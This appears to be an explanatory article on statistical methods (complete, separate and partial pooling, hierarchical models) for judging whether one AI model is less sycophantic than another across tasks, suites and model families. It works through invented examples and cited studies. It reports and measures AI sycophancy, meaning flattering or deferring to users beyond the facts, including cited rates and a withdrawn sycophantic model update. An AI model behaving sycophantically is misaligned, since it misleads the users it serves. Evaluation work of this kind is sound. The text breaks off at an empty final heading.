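# Pooling or separating groups when comparing AI models across evaluation suites: false positives and false negatives

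## Grouped scores, three ways to fit them, and the errors each invites

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or defers to a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as sycophancy, but developers still publish claims that one model is less sycophantic than another. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in its Claude Sonnet 5 model over the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

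A comparison of two AI models usually rests on hundreds or thousands of scored answers. These answers come in groups, where a group is any set of observations that share a source. An analyst can merge the groups, keep them separate, or do something in between. That choice affects how often the analyst reports a difference that doesn't exist and how often they miss a real one.

### The data behind the claim

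An evaluation suite (a published collection of tasks for scoring models) might include six sycophancy tasks. In one, a user insists on the wrong year for a battle. In another, a user asks for an honest opinion of a bad poem. Each task has 200 prompts, and a grader marks every answer as sycophantic or not. Each model gets a sycophancy rate for each task, so comparing model A with model B produces six gaps.

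That is the simple case, but there are also other suites with other tasks. Each model belongs to a model family, a group of models from one developer that share data, training methods or an ancestor. The same model may also run in several deployments, such as a chat app, a coding tool and a shop's help desk. Each deployment has its own instructions and its own scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions.

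Scores can differ greatly between groups, so a model's overall rate depends on which groups are included. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

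Groups can also be nested or crossed, and the difference matters for the analysis. *Models With Multiple Random-effects Terms*, a chapter on the statistics package lme4, explains the difference with two old laboratory datasets. In one, chemists took three casks of paste from each of ten deliveries. Each cask belongs to exactly one delivery, so casks are nested within deliveries, and "cask a" from one delivery is unrelated to "cask a" from the next. In the other, researchers tested each of six penicillin samples on all 24 plates, so samples and plates are crossed.

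AI evaluations have both nested and crossed groups. Prompts are nested within tasks, tasks within suites, and models within families. Models are crossed with tasks, because every model can attempt every task. In *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, 13 models from four developers each attempted the same 84 game-development tasks, 16 times per task.

Crossing is very useful for comparing models. Some tasks are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty hides the differences between models if the analyst looks only at each model's average. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same task removes the shared difficulty. In the data of Turkel and colleagues, the 95 per cent intervals around the models' averages overlapped for all 78 possible pairs, but the task-by-task differences separated 34 of them.

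Deployments complicate this because real data rarely contain every combination of model and scaffold. They also require the analyst to decide whether a claim is about the model or the complete system, meaning the model plus its scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports how reliably 22 benchmarks rank AI agents, where reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A customer choosing a product wants the system ranking because the scaffold is part of what they pay for, whereas a researcher comparing the models themselves would treat the scaffold's contribution as noise. Before any of the fits below makes sense, the analyst has to settle the target of the claim, which is the exact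 quantity being compared, such as performance on "these six tasks" or on "all tasks of their kind".

### Three fits

We write θ_j for the true value in group j, such as the true gap between models A and B on task j. The analyst has only a noisy estimate of θ_j from a limited number of prompts.

Complete pooling fits one value for all groups, as if they did not differ:

θ_j = μ, for every j

Separate fitting, which statisticians also call "no pooling", gives every group its own free mean and estimates it from that group's data alone:

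θ_j = μ_j, with no link between the μ_j

Partial pooling uses a hierarchical model, in which the groups differ but their true values come from a common population, typically a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The last of these lines includes the other two as extreme cases. In it, τ² is the between-group variance, or how much the true group values differ from one another, apart from sampling noise. According to a tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, a τ² of zero gives complete pooling and an infinite τ² gives no pooling. The analyst estimates τ² from the data along with the other parameters, rather than guessing it.

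Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements, is the standard classroom example. The University of Toronto's *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models*, a set of lecture notes, works through 919 measurements from 85 counties in Minnesota. Some counties have over a hundred measurements and others have one. The county of Lac Qui Parle has two, which average a high 2.60 on a logarithmic scale. Complete pooling gives the county the statewide average, 1.22. Separate fitting uses only the county's two readings and gives 2.60. Partial pooling gives 1.61, because two readings are limited evidence and the other 84 counties show that radon levels in Minnesota do not vary that much.

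Statisticians call this movement towards the common mean shrinkage. It weakens as a group's data grows, so the estimate for a county with 52 measurements barely moves. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a hierarchical model for benchmark suites in which some tasks have far fewer questions than others, because it steadies the estimates for the small tasks.

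However, the fit has to estimate τ from the groups, and a spread is harder to estimate than an average. The lme4 chapter puts the practical minimum at about six groups, which is the number of tasks in the imaginary sycophancy suite.

An ordinary regression can give each group its own mean while assuming that the noise is equally large in all of them, and textbooks still call this "no pooling". When a reader asked about this, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed in *Pooling is relative to the model* that the term does not require completely separate analyses. It only means that no information is shared between the group means.

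### When groups can share a distribution

Partial pooling relies on a judgement that the groups are exchangeable: before seeing the data, nothing known about them says which will score higher. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the formal version. A set of quantities is exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same however one shuffles the labels:

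p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)), for every reordering π

Bernardo's example is a drug trial with several dose levels, both sexes and several ethnic groups. Nobody would treat all the results as exchangeable, since a high dose should do more than a low one. Within a single combination of dose, sex and ethnic group, treating them as exchangeable is often reasonable. Bernardo then applies the same idea to the group means. If they are exchangeable too, the analyst may treat them as a random sample from some population of means. The partial-pooling line assumes this, and it also assumes that the population is normal.

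Exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows, so new information can end it. Before April 2026, an analyst might have treated Anthropic's nine topics of personal guidance as exchangeable. After reading that the rate for spirituality was 38 per cent, against 9 per cent overall, the same analyst can hardly do so for the next Claude model. The analyst can still use partial pooling by adding the known feature to the statistical model as a predictor. The estimates then shrink towards what the predictor implies instead of towards one common mean.

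### Ways to be wrong

A test gives a false positive when it finds a difference that does not exist, and a false negative when it misses one that does. Testing at the usual 5 per cent level caps the false positive rate, so if there is no difference, the test will find one 5 per cent of the time.

A sign error, or "type S" error, is reporting a difference in the wrong direction. The Stan tutorial's data include an example, though the tutorial does not use it for this purpose. The data give the hits that each of 18 baseball players made in his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season and in the rest of it. Jay Johnstone started with a success rate of 33 per cent and Billy Williams with 22 per cent. For the rest of the season, Johnstone hit 22 per cent and Williams 33 per cent. Anyone who had called Johnstone the better hitter based on the early numbers would have made a sign error.

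Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that sign errors deserve more attention than false positives, because two groups are almost never exactly equal. If the true difference is never exactly zero, a strict false positive cannot happen, and the main risk is getting the direction (a Type S error) or the size (a Type M error) wrong. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the concept incoherent and says that the calculated probabilities match existing error rates, such as the false-positive rate of a one-sided test. Gelman replies below the post that the idea helps people see what goes wrong when researchers report only significant results. They disagree more about how to describe these errors than about whether they matter, and under either view a developer who announces that model A is less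 sycophantic than model B, when the reverse is true, has made a serious mistake.

All of this concerns a single comparison. With groups there are many, and the errors accumulate. Suppose the two models are truly identical on every task, and the analyst runs an independent test at the 5 per cent level on each one. The chance that a given test stays quiet is 0.95, so the chance of at least one false positive in k tests is

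1 − 0.95^k

If tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10 per cent for two tests, 34 per cent for eight and 64 per cent for twenty. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, where "family" means the set of tests, not a family of models.

The classical remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so eight tests would each need to pass at about 0.6 per cent instead of 5. Gelman and colleagues illustrate the effect with a programme for premature infants that ran at eight sites. Seven sites had a statistically significant effect without the correction, but only five did with it. Unless the programme had no effect at the two sites that lost significance, the correction reduced the risk of false positives but introduced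 false negatives.

The game-development benchmark shows the same trade-off with AI models. If all 13 models were equally good, about four of the 78 pairs would differ significantly at the 5 per cent level by chance. Turkel and colleagues found 34 such pairs, so most of these differences must be real. After a Holm correction, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni, 15 remained significant.

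The arithmetic above affects separate fitting the most, and each separate estimate is also noisy. In the baseball data, the players' early success rates range from 16 to 40 per cent. Complete pooling would have predicted 27 per cent for everybody, and for 14 of the 18 players that prediction was closer to their success rate over the rest of the season than their own early record was. But complete pooling cannot identify the better hitters, because it gives every player the same estimate.

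Complete pooling can also produce false negatives by hiding real effects. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, from *Bayes Rules!*, follows 36 runners in their fifties and sixties through several years of the same ten-mile race. Almost all of them slowed down with age, but a model that pools their 252 results estimates a slowdown of only 0.27 minutes per year, with an 80 per cent interval that includes zero (−0.30 to 0.84). The differences between fast and slow runners obscure the trend within individual runners.

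Merging can also produce false positives by making the data look more plentiful than they are. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses results from 20 tasks, each run up to 100 times, to compare an analysis that keeps the tasks distinct with one that counts every run as a new task. Both give the same average, but in the merged analysis the standard error keeps falling as runs are added, even though there are still only 20 tasks. If the claim is about all tasks of that kind, the hundredth run of one task adds very little information about untested tasks.

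Partial pooling guards against some of these failures, but it pulls every group's estimate towards the rest, even when a group really is unusual. If model A is much worse than B on one task and about equal on the other five, partial pooling will understate that one large gap, which can lead to a false negative. The risk is greater when the groups are not exchangeable.

### When an average means something

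Averaging the groups and running one test also keeps the number of tests down. *A study is conducted on two groups* (Gelman, 2025) discusses an example. A journalist had read a medical study of two groups that received qualitatively different treatments. The paper reported only the average effect, and its author told the journalist that the team did not want to risk introducing too many comparisons.

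If the estimates of two effects, A and B, are independent and equally noisy, their average has a standard error about 30 per cent smaller than that of either one. But, as Gelman says, the study is then no longer estimating A or B. The average is only sometimes what people want to know.

Gelman gives an example of each. He and his colleagues once estimated the incumbency advantage, the electoral benefit of already holding a seat, in elections to the US Congress. When they looked at Democrats and Republicans separately, the two series looked like noisy versions of the same thing, and there was no strong theoretical reason to expect a difference. So they reported one number per year. Even if the parties differed a little, "the average incumbency advantage" is a reasonable thing to want to know.

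The other example is civil war. Some colleagues were fitting a single model to predict whether a country would be in civil war in a given year. Gelman argued for two models, one for whether a war starts in a country at peace and one for whether a war ends in a country already fighting. The causes may differ, and he saw no good reason to be interested in an average of the two processes.

A sycophancy suite could be either kind of case. If the model that corrects the wrong date is also the one that is frank about the poem, averaging the tasks resembles the incumbency case. If a model corrects dates firmly but gushes over every poem, the average describes neither behaviour. Something similar happens in the game-development benchmark, where Claude Fable 5 passed 51.7 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 51.6 per cent. Turkel and colleagues compared the two models task by task and found differences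 on 17 tasks, with one model ahead on eight and the other on nine. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one such difference on average, so nearly all of the 17 are real, even though the overall averages show almost no difference.

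## How pooling across tasks changes a comparison of two models

Partial pooling always weakens the evidence for a difference between two groups, as Gelman and colleagues show with a few lines of algebra, so an analyst who switches to it won't report more differences at the same threshold. Partial pooling does make each estimate more precise, which would make a given difference easier to detect, but it also shrinks the difference, and the shrinkage has the larger effect.

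"Model A is less sycophantic than model B" can mean several things, and the algebra applies directly to only one of them. It is therefore not a general protection against false positives when comparing AI models.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose group j has a true value θ_j, and the analyst has an estimate y_j of it with standard error s. The true values come from a normal distribution, as in the partial-pooling line above:

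y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s²)

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

For now, treat s, μ and τ as known. The analyst then has two pieces of information about θ_j, namely the group's own estimate and the fact that true values cluster around μ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two normal curves, and the product is another normal curve. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean is an average of y_j and μ, weighted by those precisions:

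mean of θ_j = (y_j/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

variance of θ_j = 1 / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Both expressions become simpler with a single weight, w = τ²/(τ² + s²), which lies between 0 and 1:

mean of θ_j = μ + w(y_j − μ)

standard deviation of θ_j = s√w

w is the fraction of a group's distance from the common mean that remains in its estimate. It is 0 under complete pooling and 1 under separate fitting.

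Now take the difference between two groups, j and k. The common mean μ cancels, leaving a difference of w(y_j − y_k) with a standard deviation of √2·s·√w. Dividing one by the other gives the z-score, the number of standard errors between the difference and zero:

z = (y_j − y_k)/(√2·s) × 1/√(1 + s²/τ²)

The first factor is the z-score from separate fitting. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The second factor equals √w and is always below 1.

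Pooling weakens the evidence because it multiplies the difference by w but multiplies the standard deviation of that difference by √w, which is larger than w when w is between 0 and 1. If w is 0.25, the difference falls to a quarter of its original size and its standard deviation falls to half, so the z-score halves.

How much partial pooling shrinks a z-score depends on how much the groups really differ (τ). A raw z-score of 2.5 drops to 2.24 if τ is twice the standard error, which is still significant. It drops to 1.77 if τ equals the standard error, and to 1.12 if τ is half the standard error. A Bonferroni correction for a given number of tests is equally strict in all three cases, whereas partial pooling is strict mainly when the groups look alike and most of the apparent differences are noise.

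Gelman and colleagues illustrate strong pooling with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, in eight schools. The separate estimates of the benefit ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. Noise alone could produce that spread, so the partially pooled estimates range only from 5 to 11, and the estimate for the school with the largest benefit drops from 28 to 11.

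Adding data from one group pulls that group's estimate less toward the overall mean, as in the radon example, but it can also make the overall mean less certain. Using data from the study of premature infants, Gelman and colleagues increased one site's sample from 138 children to 300 by resampling the same children. The site's unusual result then looked like real variation between sites, which made the overall mean less certain.

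In practice, the analyst also has to estimate μ and τ, which complicates the formula slightly. Gelman and colleagues say the basic pattern still holds.

### Six tasks and two models

To compare models A and B, let each group be a task, and let the true gap θ_j be A's sycophancy rate on task j minus B's, in percentage points. A negative gap means A is less sycophantic on that task.

Using gaps changes the meaning of τ. A model's score on a task is roughly the sum of five things:

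score = overall level + model + task + model-by-task interaction + noise

Subtracting B's score from A's removes the task term, the difficulty both models share. This leaves the average gap between the models, the model-by-task interaction (the variation in that gap from task to task), and noise. So τ² measures only the interaction. A suite could mix very easy and very hard tasks and still have a τ² of zero, as long as A's lead were the same on all of them. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about scaffolds, which can change the ranking of models if they help some more than others, but not if they help all of them equally.

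It is easy to specify a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty but still assumes the gap between two language models is the same on every task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects. Its first statistical model included a random effect for subject, which barely changed the comparisons between language models because a subject's difficulty affects all six. Adding an effect for each question lowered the standard error of a difference from 1.57 points to 1.30. Neither version lets the gap between two language models vary by subject, so 1.30 is a reasonable standard error for these 14 subjects but probably too small for a claim about new ones.

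In an invented example, two models attempt six sycophancy tasks, and the gaps between their sycophancy rates are −12, −9, −6, −3, +2 and +4 percentage points. Each gap has a standard error of 4 points, which is about right for 200 prompts per task if both models are sycophantic a fifth of the time.

The six gaps have an average of −4 and a variance of 38.8. Noise accounts for 16 of that variance (4 squared), so the estimate of τ² is the remaining 22.8. That makes τ about 4.8 points, and the weight w is 22.8/38.8, or 0.59.

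Is A less sycophantic than B? There are at least four claims an analyst could be making:

| Claim | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A is less sycophantic on one particular task, such as task 1 | θ_1 | −12, standard error 4, z = −3.00 |
| A is less sycophantic on these six tasks, on average | the mean of θ_1 to θ_6 | −4, standard error 1.63, z = −2.45 |
| A is less sycophantic on tasks of this kind | μ | −4, standard error 2.54, z = −1.57 |
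| The gap differs between tasks | τ² | 22.8, p = 0.03 for a test of zero |

The second and third rows have the same estimate from the same data, and only one of them is significant.

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

Complete pooling gives the second row. Merging six equally precise gaps divides the standard error by √6, from 4 to 1.63.

The complete-pooling model assumes that the true gap is the same on every task. That is probably false here, but the estimate and its standard error are still valid for an average of the gaps on the six tasks. *A re-appraisal of fixed effect(s) meta-analysis*, by Rice, Higgins and Lumley, makes this argument about combining medical trials. The formula that estimates a single effect common to every trial also estimates an average of the trials' effects, however those effects differ. An analyst can therefore say that A is less sycophantic on average over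 these six tasks without believing that the tasks are interchangeable.

However, Rice and colleagues also ask which average to use. The usual formula gives more weight to the more precise groups, and merging raw prompts has much the same effect. If task 1 had 1,000 prompts and the others still had 200, task 1 would supply half of all prompts and the merged gap would be −7.2 instead of −4, even though neither model had changed.

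The third claim concerns tasks that nobody has run yet. A different set of six tasks would have different true gaps, and the standard error has to include that variation:

standard error of μ = √((τ² + s²)/J)

where J is the number of tasks. With six tasks, this gives √(38.8/6), or 2.54. Because the analyst has only six gaps from which to judge their own spread, the z-score should also clear a higher bar, about 2.57 instead of 1.96. It is −1.57. The 95 per cent interval for the average gap runs from −10.5 to +2.5, so B could easily be the less sycophantic model on tasks of this kind.

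The same reversal happens with real data. Rice and colleagues use six trials of zinc lozenges for the common cold. In the precision-weighted average, zinc shortens a cold by 2.04 days, with an interval from 1.64 to 2.45. Treating the trials as a sample from a wider population gives a reduction of 1.21 days, with an interval from 2.69 days shorter to 0.28 days longer. Here the estimate changes as well as the standard error, because the trials differ in precision and the two methods weight them differently.

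Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compare 15 AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using 100 different wordings of the prompt. First they count every combination of subject, question and wording as a separate observation. With 100 questions per subject, that makes 570,000 observations, and each model gets its own distinct rank. Then they count each subject as one observation. The average gap between any two models stays the same, but the uncertainty intervals widen until three different models could be fourth from the top. Having fewer units does not seem to explain the change, since the ranks stayed stable when they used 57 randomly chosen wordings as the units instead.

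*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions ("benchmark accuracy") from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). It notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes the opposite mistake. The textbook standard error for an average treats the questions as a sample, so it is too large for a claim about only those questions. In the invented example, an analyst who wanted to know about only these six tasks and used a standard error of 2.54 would report no significant difference, although the correct standard error shows one. That would be a false negative if the difference is real.

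Analysts are more often tempted to run the merged test and then drop the words "on these six tasks" from the conclusion. Suppose A and B are equally sycophantic over all tasks of this kind, but the gap between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation (τ) of 4.8. An analyst who merges six tasks and uses 1.63 as the standard error will report a difference about 21 per cent of the time, not 5 per cent. With ten times as many prompts on every task, the rate rises to about 62 per cent. This happens because the extra prompts give a very precise estimate of the average gap on these six tasks, which is almost never exactly zero.

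Even μ is an average, which may not be what a customer needs. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) compare eight real medical trials, whose results are similar, with 80 invented ones, whose results vary widely. The average effect and its standard error are identical in the two sets, though a doctor would draw very different conclusions from them. Higgins et al. recommend also reporting a prediction interval, which is the range where the true effect in one new study would probably fall. The variance used to calculate it is τ² plus the squared standard error of μ. For the six tasks, their formula gives a range from −19 to +11 points, so A's better average is very little help in predicting the result on the next sycophancy task someone writes.

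This analysis treats the six tasks as a sample, but researchers chose them, often with earlier suites in mind. Higgins and colleagues face the same objection, because medical studies are not drawn at random either. They answer that the model requires only exchangeability, which does not depend on random sampling. That justifies the calculation, but the analyst still has to say what "tasks of this kind" includes. If a suite's designers kept only tasks on which models tend to differ, the result applies to tasks selected that way.

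### One task at a time

Some users care about a single task. A teacher may only want to know which model gives franker feedback on essays.

Fitted separately, tasks 1 and 2 pass the 1.96 threshold, with z-scores of −3.00 and −2.25. After a Bonferroni correction for six tests, the threshold is 2.64 and only task 1 survives. Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves:

| Task | Separate gap | z | Partially pooled gap | z |
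|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −3.00 | −8.7 | −2.68 |
| 2 | −9 | −2.25 | −6.9 | −2.14 |
| 3 | −6 | −1.50 | −5.2 | −1.60 |
| 4 | −3 | −0.75 | −3.4 | −1.05 |
| 5 | +2 | +0.50 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 6 | +4 | +1.00 | +0.7 | +0.22 |

The evidence on task 3 has become slightly stronger. This may look like a contradiction of the formula, but the formula is about the difference between two groups. Here the groups are tasks, and "A is less sycophantic on task 3" compares one group with zero. Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the common gap of −4, and zero plays no special role. Task 3 started at −6, so it moved only a little, and its standard error fell from 4 to about 3.2. (That figure allows for uncertainty in μ, which cancels when comparing two tasks but matters here.)

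If the common gap were zero, partial pooling would weaken the evidence on every task, and Gelman and colleagues' argument would carry over. The multiplier also applies directly if the analyst makes *models* the groups, so that A and B both shrink towards the average model. But when one model seems to be ahead overall, pooling across tasks moves each task's estimate towards that lead. This is sensible if the lead is real, but if it arose by chance from six unusual tasks, it distorts all six estimates. On task 5, the raw data favour B by 2 points, while the pooled estimate favours A by half a point. Neither difference is close to significant, but an analyst who picks a winner on every task would switch from B to A.

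The weight of 0.59 is also much less certain than it looks. Six gaps are enough to suggest that τ is above zero, but a 90 per cent interval for it runs from about 1 to about 12 points. Across that range, w rises from 0.09 to 0.91 and the pooled gap on task 1 goes from −4.7 to −11.2. Even with 14 studies, Higgins and colleagues' example has a 95 per cent interval for τ² that runs from practically zero to more than eight times the central estimate. They therefore favour a fully Bayesian fit, which averages over the plausible values of τ instead of picking one. The prior for τ then influences the answer somewhat, so with six tasks an analyst should try more than one prior.

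### Whether the gap differs between tasks

The z-score formula was designed for the fourth claim, which compares the gaps on two tasks. The gaps on tasks 1 and 6 differ by 16 points with a standard error of 5.66, so the raw z-score is −2.83. Partial pooling multiplies this by √0.59, giving −2.17, which is still beyond the 1.96 threshold in absolute value. Of the 15 possible pairs among six tasks, three exceed the threshold under separate fitting, but only this one does under partial pooling. None is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests.

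People often judge this claim in a much worse way, by noting that A's lead is significant on some tasks and not on others. The gap is significant on task 2 and not on task 3, yet the two gaps differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of 5.66. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives a more striking case. A p-value of 0.2 usually counts as no evidence and one of 0.005 as strong evidence, but if they come from two identical experiments, the results (z-scores of 1.28 and 2.81) differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

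A single test of whether all six gaps are equal avoids choosing pairs, and it gives the p-value of 0.03 in the table of claims. Higgins and colleagues discourage relying on this test, because effects are almost never identical and the size of τ is more informative than a test of whether it is zero. They are more interested in whether the effects all point in the same direction. In the example, a test for that is far from significant. Its statistic, which sums the evidence that A is worse on tasks 5 and 6, is 1.25, and the threshold is 7.48. So A's lead probably varies, but these data don't establish that B is better on any task. Higgins and colleagues warn that such tests have poor power, so they will often miss a real reversal.

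### More prompts or more tasks

An evaluator who is unhappy with a z-score of −1.57 will want more data. Writing σ² for the variance of the gap from prompt to prompt within a task, and n for the number of prompts per task, the standard error for tasks of this kind is

√(τ²/J + σ²/(J·n))

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. With six tasks and an unlimited number of prompts, the standard error in the example would fall no lower than √(22.8/6), or 1.95. If the average gap stayed at −4, the z-score would be −2.05, smaller in magnitude than the 2.57 needed with six tasks.

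The table below gives the standard error for several designs, and the chance of a significant result if the true average gap really is −4 and τ is 4.8:

| Tasks | Prompts per task | Total prompts | Standard error | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 2.54 | 25% |
| 6 | 400 | 2,400 | 2.27 | 30% |
| 6 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.95 | 38% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 2.14 | 40% |
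| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 1.90 | 52% |
| 12 | 200 | 2,400 | 1.80 | 53% |

With six tasks, the chance of a false negative never falls below 62 per cent, however many prompts the evaluator uses. Spreading the original 1,200 prompts over 12 tasks makes that chance slightly lower than this minimum. The standard error is larger than with unlimited prompts on six tasks, but the threshold falls to 2.20.

Psychologists know this ceiling from experiments in which many people respond to the same few pictures or words. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that as participants are added in such designs, the chance of detecting an effect typically levels off below 100 per cent, at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and may be low.

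The same limit applies to repeated answers to the same prompt. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of a benchmark score into the randomness of the answers and the variation between prompts. Extra answers per prompt reduce only the first.

A new task usually takes more work than a new prompt, since someone has to design it and check the grading. If τ is small, adding prompts may be a better use of that effort. Evaluators can estimate τ first to find out, but they need a reasonable number of tasks to do so.

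### With only one suite

The six tasks come from one suite, and its authors had their own idea of sycophancy, their own style of prompt and perhaps a single grader for everything. Another team's suite might favour B throughout. To allow for this, give each suite its own shift in the gap, with variance ω² between suites. For B suites of J tasks each, the standard error for sycophancy tasks in general becomes

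√(ω²/B + τ²/(B·J) + s²/(B·J))

This formula simplifies one by Hardy and colleagues that also includes scaffolds. They prove that adding tasks can never remove the benchmark or scaffold terms. They also show that a fixed number of tasks gives a more reliable ranking when spread over more benchmarks, as long as models' relative standing varies at all between benchmarks. The proof optimistically assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative and that adding one requires no extra resources. Measuring how large these terms are in practice requires real benchmark data.

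ω² cannot be estimated from one suite. Every task in the suite carries the same shift, so the average gap of −4 is the sum of the general gap and the suite's shift, and no calculation on these data can separate the two. The six gaps would look the same whether ω were 0 or 10. If ω were 3 points, the standard error for the general claim would be 3.9 and the z-score about −1.0. Even an infinite number of tasks from the same suite would only bring that standard error down to 3.

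Hierarchical software may not flag the problem. Given a prior for ω, a Bayesian program will return an estimate and an interval, but the estimate will be little more than the prior. Hardy and colleagues warn that priors can stabilize weakly supported estimates but cannot replace links missing from the data. Their own data rarely contain the same combination of model, scaffold and task more than once, so they could not separate the three-way interaction from noise and left the two combined. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models perform across languages, also has only one accuracy figure for each combination of model, benchmark and language. Standard software often failed to fit the full model, which was one reason for using a Bayesian one. The Bayesian model solves the fitting problem, but each combination still has only one observation.

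Estimating ω², the variation between suites, requires at least two suites, and with only two the estimate is very imprecise because it rests on a single difference between them. The average gap then has to exceed 12.7 standard errors to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

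## What changes when models are grouped into families

So far the groups have been tasks or suites. An analyst can also treat the models as the groups and use all their scores to help estimate each one. The analyst then has to decide what to shrink each model's estimate towards. The simplest choice is the average of every model in the comparison. But analysts nearly always know which family a model belongs to, and siblings (models in the same family) may well behave alike. If a developer's last four models were all very sycophantic, its fifth probably will be too, so the models are not exchangeable.

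Pollsters have the same problem with the 50 US states. Shrinking a small state's estimate towards the national average is a mistake when they already know how the state usually votes, so they add each state's region and past vote as predictors. Analysts comparing AI models can use each model's family as a predictor in the same way.

### A third level

The family version of partial pooling adds one line to the earlier model. Write y_m for model m's sycophancy rate on a test, θ_m for its true rate and φ_f for the mean of its family f:

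y_m ~ Normal(θ_m, s²)

θ_m ~ Normal(φ_f, τ²)

φ_f ~ Normal(μ, κ²)

A model's score varies around its true rate because the test has a limited number of prompts. The true rates of models in a family vary around their family's mean with standard deviation τ, and family means vary around an overall mean μ with standard deviation κ. Statisticians call this a two-fold nested model. *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) writes it equivalently as an overall mean plus a group effect, a subgroup effect and noise.

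If κ is zero, family membership has no effect, and every model's estimate shrinks towards the same mean. If κ is very large, each family's average is estimated from its own models alone.

In the two invented examples below, the standard error s is 4 percentage points, as it would be for a model tested on 100 prompts that is sycophantic a fifth of the time. The within-family standard deviation τ is 3 percentage points. The shrinkage formula therefore gives a model's own score a weight of 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, and the family mean a weight of 0.64.

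### A bad release from a good family

Suppose a developer's models average 20 per cent on a sycophancy test and its new release scores 35 per cent. If we treat the family mean as known, the estimate for the new release is 20 + 0.36 × 15, or 25.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

If the release's true sycophancy rate is 35 per cent, the analysis understates the regression by almost two thirds, and its 95 per cent interval, from 20.7 to 30.1, doesn't include the true rate. Developers do ship regressions, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

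The formula in effect treats the release as 5.4 points worse than its family and attributes the other 9.6 points to an unlucky set of prompts. This split is sensible for most releases, and over many of them it gives smaller errors than the raw scores. It fails for a release with a training fault, because τ = 3 implies that such releases almost never happen.

An analyst can still spot the problem by checking the raw score before trusting the shrunken one. If the assumptions hold, scores should scatter around the family mean with a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so a score at least 15 points away should turn up about once in 370 releases. More prompts also help. With 1,600 of them, s falls to 1, the weight rises to 0.9, and a score of 35 leads to an estimate of 33.5.

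### A confident difference from a two-point gap

Suppose models A and B come from different families. A scores 24 per cent in a family that averages 20, and B scores 26 per cent in a family that averages 30. When the models are fitted separately, B leads by 2 points with a standard error of 5.66, so z is 0.35 and there is little evidence of a difference.

Partial pooling lowers A's estimate to 21.4 and raises B's to 28.6. The gap grows to 7.1 points, its standard deviation falls to 3.4, and z becomes 2.10. An analyst using the usual threshold would now conclude that A is less sycophantic than B.

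This could not happen in the earlier algebra, where both groups shrank towards the same mean and the mean cancelled. Here the two means differ:

pooled gap = w × (gap between scores) + (1 − w) × (gap between family means)

With these numbers, that is 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 10, or about 7.1 points. Of these, 6.4 come from the family averages, which mostly reflect other models' scores.

If A and B belonged to the same family, the second term would be zero, the gap would shrink to 0.7 and z to 0.21. This kind of pooling can therefore only weaken a comparison between a developer's new model and its old one, such as Claude Sonnet 5 against Sonnet 4.6, but it can strengthen or even reverse a comparison between developers. If A had scored 26 and B 24, B would be ahead by 2 points on the raw scores, but A would be ahead by 5.7 on the pooled estimates.

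The z-score of 2.10 is correct only if the family means are known exactly. If the analyst estimates each mean with a standard error of 2, which requires about six models per family, z falls to 1.85 and the difference is no longer significant. With three models per family, z is about 1.66.

Pooling can produce a false positive when two models from different families have the same true rate. Suppose the family means are 20 and 30, but A and B both have a true rate of 25. The pooled analysis (with known family means) would report a difference about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for separate fitting. Such cases are rare if true rates vary around the family means with a standard deviation of 3, because a model from B's family would then match or beat one from A's in fewer than 1 per cent of random pairs. They would be more common if models within a family varied more, or if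 the family means were closer together, than in this invented example.

### How alike siblings are

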